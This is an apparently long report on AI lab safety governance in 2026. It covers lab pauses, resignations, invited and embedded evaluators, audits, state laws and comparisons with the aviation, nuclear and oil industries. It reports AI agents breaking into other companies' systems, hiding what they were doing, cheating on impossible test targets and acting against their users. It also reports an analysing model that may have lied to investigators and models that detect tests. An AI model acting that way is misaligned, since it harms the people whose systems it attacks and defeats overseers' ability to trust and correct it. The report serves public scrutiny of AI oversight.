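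In July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help create a way of slowing AI development if necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter within hours. Some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter.

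*Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reported on 12 September that Amodei and Sam Altman had both called for a slowdown and that OpenAI would delay its listing. A delay removes one deadline, but it also means OpenAI waits longer for the money from the listing. Companies also postpone listings when they expect a better price later, so the decision alone doesn't prove that OpenAI put safety first.

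Later that month OpenAI held back a finished product, which gives up revenue more directly. Smith's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026) reported that the company had scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, while KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) described a delayed release. Either decision would be a marked change from OpenAI's release of the sycophantic update in April 2025.

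### Restraint or marketing

Some critics think the labs' public alarm is partly advertising, since warning about a product's power also tells customers how powerful it is. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, called OpenAI's first statement on Hugging Face "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Nolan observed that the two labs now seemed to be competing to look more attuned to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left. Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, called the labs "lousy messengers" but thought ignoring them would be foolish.

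Hutchins's criticism is fairly convincing for the July announcement, which took little effort to write. It is less convincing for the pauses, because a two-week halt in training is an expensive way to get attention, though outsiders have to take the labs' word for how much work they stopped.

Labs also have a commercial reason to pause, apart from publicity. Suppose a second breach would knock 5%, or $50 billion, off the value of a company worth $1 trillion. A pause that costs $1 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of that breach by two percentage points. These numbers are invented, but Hausman reasons the same way about the owners of nuclear reactors. The prospect of a listing may therefore have encouraged caution at both labs once the danger was public. It would do much less to prevent a hazard unknown outside the company, because investors couldn't react to it.

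A lab risks less by calling for everyone to slow down than by slowing down alone, because its rivals would have to slow down too. The September calls are therefore weaker evidence of restraint than the pauses, but they fit what Anthropic argued in February. If the problem with a pause is that competitors overtake whoever pauses, the obvious remedy is an agreement that covers all of them. In a statement quoted by thezvi, Pachocki said that labs and countries urgently need tools for coordinating on this.

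Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who criticised its testing in 2025, called the pauses "a good first step". He wants slowdowns that are predictable and that outsiders can verify, instead of ones each lab decides on after something has gone wrong. He also told Nolan that the companies still seemed to lack serious controls to prevent such incidents.

### The people who left

Several employees left during the year, but only some of them objected to commercial pressure. In the most direct case, a researcher resigned from OpenAI in February after two years because of "deep reservations" about its new plan for advertising in ChatGPT. KFGO reports that she saw "a potential for manipulating users". Advertising gives OpenAI another reason to keep people using ChatGPT. She did not claim that the company had already manipulated anyone.

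That same week the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed its plan to allow erotica. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Without more evidence, it is unclear whether OpenAI punished her for raising a safety concern. The company's dismissal of three other safety researchers in the autumn is also in dispute.

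Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and warned that the company was reckless to keep developing advanced AI. On the day of the listing, he joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters. They wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. Adler told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed".

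These are objections to building such systems at all, so Anthropic could follow all its safety procedures without answering them. In Nolan's other interviews, three former employees and two people familiar with the company said it had at times struggled to keep a safety-conscious culture as it grew. Growth on that scale might have weakened the culture even without pressure from investors. Anthropic replied that it remained true to its original vision and wanted AI companies to compete on safety.

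David Robinson left OpenAI in October after three and a half years. He says he led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied its major launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that the company's "culture is broken", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

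Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's practice of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this "guarantees periodic failures", which get bigger as the systems become more capable. The practice also benefits OpenAI commercially, because a product can earn money while the company is still finding its faults. It worked tolerably for the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, which OpenAI could withdraw within days. KOGO reports that Robinson wants AI companies to meet standards closer to those of the nuclear industry, where operators can't wait until an accident to learn what to fix.

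## Who checks AI labs, and on whose terms

David Robinson wants AI companies to learn from the nuclear industry, which has a regulator that can shut down a plant. None of the outsiders who examined AI labs' safety claims in late 2026 had comparable power over a new model, and most saw only what the lab agreed to show.

| Who checks | Who grants access | Who pays | What they can publish | Can they stop a release? |
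| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lab's own staff | The lab | The lab | What the lab approves | Only if its leaders agree |
| Invited evaluators such as METR | The lab | METR takes no fee, but labs give it free access and computing | Their own report, after the lab removes confidential details | No |
| US government testing centre | The lab, voluntarily | Taxpayers | It has stopped publishing its research | No |
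| UK AI Security Institute | The lab, voluntarily | Taxpayers | Selected findings | No |
| State regulators | State law, which requires documents and reports | Taxpayers | Labs must publish their safety frameworks | No, but they can seek fines afterwards |

A lab's staff know its models best, but they depend on the lab for their jobs. Alan Chan, who studies AI policy at the think tank GovAI, said outsiders can't fully rely on labs to report how safe their models are (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He pointed out that labs run new models internally before much safety testing and with some safeguards off. OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that safeguards were off during tests in which their models broke into other companies' systems.

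Checks before release can achieve only a limited amount. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, so even an evaluator with the power to block releases would have had no release to block.

Outsiders have begun to examine internal models too. In May 2026 METR published a report on the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, it documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. All four companies took part voluntarily, but METR can test some Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's, without the developer's involvement because anyone can download them.

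### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), sets out their terms in unusual detail.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI asked for the question about whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The answer could shift some blame away from OpenAI, but the question was reasonable, because an estimated 30 to 40% of the test's targets were impossible to hack in the required way and agents given those targets looked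 for ways to cheat.

Several other subjects were out of scope:

- the agents' use of message boards in May, and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes
- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- how training had produced the behaviour

The three researchers could therefore study what the agents did, but not how the company had managed them. The history of missed warnings in May and June comes from OpenAI's own account, which they did not check.

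The original plan allowed the researchers two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, and gave them more data each time. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Greenblatt wrote that their understanding of the incident "shifted greatly" during that visit, so a report written after the planned two days would probably have been wrong in important ways.

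They could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said the model was unavailable to its own researchers too. They could ask for data from OpenAI's systems but not retrieve it themselves. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whereas the investigators of the Texas City explosion conducted 370 interviews.

The three had too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

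Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and thought the exercise set an excellent precedent. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, also credited OpenAI for inviting the researchers, but objected that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". Cotra herself said that nobody should have to rely on companies to bring in investigators voluntarily. In a September letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had provided data for only a limited period and whether it had refused the researchers anything. Representative Casar's office said in a letter that Congress must hold hearings and conduct its own full investigation.

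### What invited evaluators can publish

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the Hugging Face report except a general description of the terms. The researchers could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they said it had not, except where noted. OpenAI also limited the public report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, though the researchers' private report to the company contained more than 100.

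METR does not accept payment for its assessments, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. It used free computing from OpenAI worth about $400,000 in this investigation, but this covered a cost of the work and gave METR no profit.

Outside investigators face a more serious pressure when they need to be invited back. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew their report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They said this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. Readers can't correct for the effect because the footnote doesn't identify the judgment calls. An inspector with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

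In an earlier review, for example, METR (2025) disclosed that it had removed one passage at OpenAI's request. The passage compared a published OpenAI paper with an earlier draft, to show how the company had responded to METR's advice on its danger thresholds. OpenAI considered the draft confidential. METR's conclusions stayed the same, but readers lost some evidence of how OpenAI had responded to criticism.

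In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months there studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within that run.

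This gives evaluators much more time than the Hugging Face researchers had, but less access than an employee has. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another AI safety group, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The House committee learned much of what it knew about Boeing's 737 MAX from the company's internal messages, and these evaluators won't see OpenAI's.

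*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rules on what Apollo can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which is valuable because it would at least warn readers that something was missing.

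Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but thought it did not meet Altman's pledge. He also thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

### Three dismissals

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni also worked on. Wang was a programme manager.

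OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR.

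The three dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email, but that the company had given her that access for recruiting and she had asked its IT staff to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three denied, in a joint letter, leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to a news site.

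Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company with dangerous technology needs to protect sensitive information, and an employee can break a rule while doing useful safety work. But OpenAI has not published the evidence that would support its account. The three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or narrow auditors' access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks later, so the first fear has not come true.

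Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators. The new programme depends on those conversations, much as the FAA depended on Boeing's authorised representatives to speak up.

### Government testers and voluntary audits

The US government's testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there.

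Closer supervision might solve the coordination problems that a White House official cited. It also puts the testers closer to politicians who want American companies to stay ahead of China. No source identifies a test result that changed because of this, but outsiders would struggle to notice such a change while the centre publishes nothing. The White House also finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

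Britain's AI Security Institute likewise depends on cooperation, because Britain has no dedicated AI law that would let the institute demand a model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with both governments' institutes and with private evaluators.

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord that called for independent audits and stronger internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the approach as self-regulatory. Under dates agreed in early December, the companies are each to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month, with minimum internal standards to follow by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model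 safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

An auditor that a lab chooses and pays has a conflict of interest much like that of Boeing's authorised representatives. Companies hire their own financial auditors too, but the law sets standards for those audits and punishes false accounts. AI safety auditors have no comparable standards yet.

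### What state law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, protects whistleblowers and makes companies report serious safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

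The RAISE Act caps fines for a first violation at $1 million. The legislature had passed a maximum of $10 million, which the governor negotiated down. For a company worth $1 trillion, $1 million is a millionth of its value, so the fine is a much weaker deterrent than the accompanying publicity.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Unlike an invited evaluation, the audit won't depend on whether the lab wants one. But labs now release several major models a year, so an annual audit will often examine decisions about models that customers are already using.

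### Capture by weak rules or by strict ones

Companies can also shape these laws. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how regulatory capture could happen in American AI policy. The experts worried mainly that the industry would obtain weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which problems policymakers work on), 13 advocacy such as lobbying, 10 influence over academic research, and 9 control of information.

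The interviews show what experts feared, but they don't measure how often it happens. Still, the Hugging Face investigation is a clear example of control of information, because policymakers who want to know how OpenAI handled the early warnings have to rely on OpenAI for that information.

The AI industry has funded both sides of the debate over regulation. In 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, acting personally, helped start Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. The fund opposes strict state rules and campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Anthropic had also endorsed SB 53 before California passed it.

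David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, makes the opposite charge, that labs ask for regulation to hold back competitors. In 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". His charge is close to Stigler's original theory, in which an industry uses the state to keep rivals out. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, similarly accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate freely downloadable models out of existence.

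The accusation has some merit because fixed costs take a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue. A $5 million audit would take 1% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million a year, but only 0.05% for one earning $10 billion. New York's revenue threshold protects start-ups from this burden, but not mid-sized challengers.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposes rules that would require much more of labs than the state laws do. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and to let the government block risky training. Labs would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the plan regulatory capture.

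Amodei's plan would help Anthropic in one way, because its rivals would have to wait too. But it would also let the government stop Anthropic's training, which is an odd power to offer an administration that has blacklisted the company. Anthropic's motives don't determine whether the plan would make AI safer, since a rule can protect the public and also benefit the company that proposed it.

Who writes the detailed requirements matters more. The FDA let 25 drug companies design the safety programme for opioids, and the resulting controls were weaker than those one company's consultants had drafted. A regulator that relied on labs for its technical knowledge could also accept weak controls, or adopt requirements that only the biggest labs can meet. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and funding researchers independently of the industry, which would help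 prevent both kinds of regulatory capture.

### Accident investigators for AI

According to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026), Altman told a conference in September that some accidents are unavoidable with new technology, and cited aviation's FAA and NTSB as models because investigators study each accident and feed the lessons back into the system. Sacks responded to Altman's and Amodei's calls for a slower pace by telling developers to stop "pretending you need anyone else's permission".

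An AI version of the NTSB would fix much of what was wrong with the Hugging Face investigation. The NTSB decides what to examine, can compel companies to provide evidence and publishes its own conclusions. It doesn't need Boeing's permission for future investigations, and after the door plug accident it criticised both Boeing and the FAA.

Besides accident investigation, aviation's system requires the FAA to certify an aircraft before it carries passengers and allows the FAA to ground it afterwards. Amodei's proposals are closer to these powers than to accident investigation, because they would let the government intervene before anything has gone wrong.

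## What the cases share, and where AI labs differ

People who want an FAA or an NTSB for AI assume that AI labs can fail in the ways aircraft makers and oil companies have. The table compares the five industrial cases with OpenAI, the AI lab with the most public evidence. "Documented" means an investigation, a court or the company's own records or statements support the entry. "Alleged" means staff, plaintiffs or reporters have described the problem, but the company disputes it or nobody has confirmed it. "Absent" means there is no good public evidence of the problem, though it may still have happened.

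| Mechanism | 737 MAX design | Boeing's Renton factory | Texas City | Deepwater Horizon | OxyContin | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule pressure | Documented | Alleged | Documented | Documented | Absent | Alleged |
| Misleading proxy measures | Absent | Absent | Documented | Documented | Absent | Documented |
| Captured or dependent oversight | Documented | Absent | Absent | Documented | Documented | Documented |
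| Withheld safety information | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented |
| Divided responsibility | Documented | Documented | Absent | Documented | Documented | Documented |
| Pay tied to output | Documented | Absent | Documented | Documented | Documented | Absent |

Only the Deepwater Horizon case has all six. OxyContin did far more harm, yet Purdue had neither a deadline nor a misleading safety measure. It kept selling the drug despite evidence of the danger in its own figures. Counting the documented cells is therefore a poor way to judge how dangerous a company is.

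Withheld information appears in every column, partly because the row includes anything that someone knew and did not pass on, for whatever reason. Hindsight also contributes, since somebody in any company with thousands of employees will have noticed something odd.

The reasons for the silence differ more. Boeing's staff had a financial motive, but on the Deepwater Horizon, fear of reprisals may have contributed. The National Commission's *Changing Business as Usual* describes a survey of the rig's crew a few weeks before the blowout, in which 46% of respondents felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The same survey found the rig "relatively strong" in many of the core aspects of safety management.

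Having one company in charge didn't prevent the explosion at Texas City, where BP owned and ran the unit itself. Dividing responsibility can even improve safety. After losing the submarine Thresher in 1963, the US Navy set up a safety programme called SUBSAFE that deliberately splits authority. The managers in charge of a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third office enforces the rules. Before SUBSAFE, the Navy lost about one submarine every three years outside combat. When the Commission reported, the Navy had not lost any submarine certified under the programme. Better technology may explain some of that, but each office also knew what it could refuse. BP, Halliburton and Transocean had no such arrangement for the last days at Macondo.

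OpenAI's "alleged" and "absent" cells could change if a court or Congress obtained its internal messages. Finding no written order to rush a test would not prove that tests weren't rushed. An engineer who had worked on a BP platform in the North Sea told the Commission, "No one's ever asked to cut corners or take a risk", but said it often ended up like that. For Anthropic, only dependent oversight would count as documented, because labs decide which evaluators to admit. The lack of other documented problems could mean that Anthropic is better run or that fewer people have investigated it.

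### Tests without a pass mark

Boeing's engineers knew what the FAA required in a wind-up turn, but AI labs mostly have no agreed standard to meet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposals for federal regulation went into much more detail about overriding other laws than about how to measure dangers, where to set limits or who should carry out assessments.

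Without a standard, it is hard to tell how much a shortened test matters, though statistics can give a partial answer. If a model shows no dangerous behaviour in *n* random trials, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Cutting a test from 3,000 trials to 300 therefore raises that limit from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

That calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Boeing did not have to question the second assumption for its aircraft, but AI labs may have to. David Robinson, the former OpenAI employee, warns that models are getting better at detecting tests and might behave differently afterwards, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, an AFP report from October 2026.

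Oil drilling in 2010 was closer to AI than aviation was, because the pressure test at Macondo had no standard procedure. But the crew at least knew what a good result looked like.

### Growth with investors' money

BP's executives asked Texas City to cut its budget by 25%. No comparable demand is publicly known at OpenAI or Anthropic, which are spending heavily to grow. They can afford more testers but still have limited time to test before a competitor's next release. Financial pressure at a lab is therefore more likely to take the form of a deadline or a usage target than a cut to the safety budget.

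*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric that adds to Shavell's account of firms that can't pay for the harm they cause. In this model, a company that fails loses its future profits as well as its present assets, so it has an incentive to avoid failing. It may take more care than society would want if an accident is the main threat to its survival, but it takes less care than Shavell's model predicts if the main threat is poor profits, because spending on safety then makes failure more likely.

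Suppose a lab's owners expect future profits worth $100 billion. Delaying a model's release by three months would lower the chance of a ruinous accident by one percentage point, but raise the chance of running out of money by five. The delay would save the owners $1 billion on average and cost them $5 billion, so they release the model without delay. If the accident would also do $1 trillion of harm to other people, the delay would have prevented $10 billion of that harm on average.

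Alberto Toscano notes in *The Superintelligence Racket* (nuclear-news, 2026) that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has shown it can reliably make a profit. That suggests the pessimistic version of the model applies, although both have raised enormous sums so far. The model also fits less neatly when a company's product will either succeed greatly or fail.

Venture capitalists make most of their money from a few big successes, so they reward founders for taking large risks and growing fast. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that the lab willing to build the most powerful systems fastest is probably also the one that most underestimates the danger. For example, five labs could each have a model with a 5% chance of causing a disaster if released, but estimate that chance at 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%. If each lab accepts only risks below 2%, the lab that estimates 1% will release its model,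 even though the average estimate is correct. Adding more labs makes it more likely that at least one will underestimate the danger this badly.

### What a lab can take back

OpenAI replaced the ChatGPT update that flattered users in about a day, while the FAA took more than four months after the first 737 MAX crash to ground the aircraft. Withdrawing a product this fast is an advantage, but a bad update can also reach hundreds of millions of people within days, and no lab can recall copies of a model that people have downloaded.

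Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". That approach works badly when the first serious mistake, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, could be irreversible.

### Public warnings and private use

Boeing and Purdue played down the hazards of their products, whereas the leaders of AI labs talk about catastrophe in public. Anthropic's prospectus has 335 pages, 93 of them about risks. Toscano thinks the warnings and the pursuit of profit have become "one and the same enterprise".

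Whatever their motives, lab leaders can't easily be as confident as NASA's managers were before Challenger, but they can still be overconfident about a particular model or security alert. Admitting a danger also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. Managers at Texas City used a slide to tell supervisors that the site was unsafe, and four months later staff restarted a unit that had a faulty gauge.

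Labs also use their models before releasing them, whereas an airliner mostly endangers the public once it is in service. A lab is therefore more like a refinery, where the hazard comes from running the plant, than an aircraft factory. Google has proposed that labs submit models for review up to 30 days before release, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. By then, a lab might have been using the model internally for months.

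### Should labs copy other industries?

The Center for AI Policy, which wanted binding rules for AI, drew a lesson from the 737 MAX in *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024). It thought that AI executives probably meant what they said about safety, but that approaching launch dates would tempt them to take shortcuts that could become habits. It concluded that relying on companies to regulate themselves could be deadly.

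The part about habits fits what happened at NASA and Texas City. The Boeing case is a weaker argument for regulation, because the FAA already had the power to stop the MAX but didn't know enough about MCAS to use it. A law that gave an AI regulator strong powers but left it dependent on labs for information could fail in the same way.

Robinson wants AI labs to copy aviation and nuclear power by using several layers of safeguards, so that a human error "does not open a door to disaster". His view carries weight because he oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Layers also help when nobody fully understands the hazard, since one may catch what another misses.

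However, this works only if the layers fail for different reasons. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 times and their failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a million times. But if a model can defeat all three with a single trick in one case out of 1,000, the overall risk is about a thousand times higher. Robinson himself says that the industry has failed even to define alignment, the training of AI to respect human values, so engineers may struggle to design layers that don't share a weakness.

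Sceptics doubt that most of these practices would transfer to AI labs. Checklists work in aviation because crews repeat well-understood tasks and investigators know which steps prevent accidents, whereas AI researchers keep trying things nobody has done before. If a lab imposed expensive procedures that didn't fit the work, staff might treat them as paperwork and start skipping them, which is how normalization of deviance begins. Boeing's 50 pages of instructions on removing parts had a similar effect, even though aviation is the industry that checklists suit best.

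This objection is a good reason not to copy procedures wholesale, but it applies less to habits that don't require a detailed understanding of the hazard, such as encouraging a junior pilot to tell the captain about a mistake. The researchers covered by *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) are more optimistic about adapting safety rules from other industries. One idea is to require AI developers to show that certain risks are below set thresholds before they proceed, as nuclear operators must. Developers would first need a way to measure those risks.

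### How nuclear operators police each other

Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that AI companies are "hostages of one another", and he offers the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a blueprint. After a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down in 1979, American nuclear plant owners realised that one company's accident could ruin them all, so they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants.

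INPO's inspectors visited every plant once every 24 months for five or six weeks, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*, written after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. They gave each operator a report card and recommendations. The reviews were harsh but private, and Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes their influence more to the chief executives who took part than to fines or public embarrassment.

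Two other organisations also help INPO. The industry's mutual insurer covers only plant owners that belong to INPO, and it uses INPO's inspections to set premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can revoke a plant's licence. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that INPO once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by leaking damaging information to the NRC.

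*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) says the United States has had no nuclear accident since Three Mile Island. This record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if 100 reactors each had a 1-in-5,000 chance of a serious accident every year, there would still be a 41% chance of going 45 years without one.

More common events provide better evidence. American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island, and by 2010 they had run more than 90% of the time for three years. A 1998 MIT study modelled INPO's effects and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and selling reactors to independent companies gave owners another reason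 to keep them running.

A shared reputation can also encourage companies to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and the case ended abruptly.

### What labs would need for an INPO

AI labs share a reputation to some extent, but they lack most of the other conditions that made INPO work. Utilities sold electricity in separate areas at regulated prices, so they lost little by helping each other. AI labs compete for the same customers and guard their methods. According to the Oil & Gas Journal, trade secrets and competition law would make INPO's approach harder to copy in oil. They would make it harder to copy in AI too.

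Bhardwaj also points out that when one lab pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel they have to follow. In nuclear power, one utility's carelessness gave the others no reason to hurry. Fear of a shared disaster makes labs more careful, but every release also raises the fear of being overtaken, which makes them less careful.

The nearest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates some work on risk. An article in Lawfare reports that every major lab except Elon Musk's xAI belongs to it, but that it has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. In the oil industry, a similarly weak group, the American Petroleum Institute, wrote drilling standards while also lobbying for the companies that had to follow them. One industry representative told the National Commission that the institute's safety standards increasingly reflected the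 "lowest common denominator".

The missing authority could come from a body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Google proposed such a body in June 2026, and by July the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to another Lawfare article. In September the labs and the White House agreed on a voluntary accord instead. Steinbock (2026) objects in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* that the accord has no effective means of enforcement.

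Labs might not set up anything stronger until there is a disaster. From 1975, the law required every US nuclear operator to help pay for a major accident at any plant in the country after it happened, but operators only started policing each other after the accident at Three Mile Island.

Even INPO may be losing influence. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a government programme for new reactors belongs to INPO's programme for suppliers. Many of the newcomers are Silicon Valley start-ups, and one told him it was "too early" to commit. The NRC's chair has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer government inspections. If self-policing depends partly on the threat of tougher regulation, fewer inspections could weaken it.

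### Reporting mistakes in confidence

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood similar instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The FAA responded with a scheme for reporting such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. Its staff remove identifying details, look for patterns and warn the industry. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish people. If it learns of an unintentional violation another way, it usually waives the penalty for anyone who reported the violation to NASA within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

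It is hard to say how many crashes this has prevented. In the 1950s there were 14 or 15 major airline accidents a year, according to *Changing Business as Usual*. By 1991 there were four or five, although airlines were making at least ten times as many flights, so the accident rate per flight had fallen by more than 95%. But NASA's scheme started halfway through that period, and jet engines, radar and better training helped too. We can't judge the scheme's effect from the number of reports either, because it rises when people become more honest as well as when flying becomes more dangerous.

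Confidential reporting in aviation depends on an organization that collects reports but can't punish anyone, a regulator willing to waive some penalties, and enough pilots that a report doesn't reveal who wrote it. AI has no comparable scheme. The state laws protect whistleblowers and require labs to report serious incidents, but that is different from letting an employee describe a near miss in confidence.

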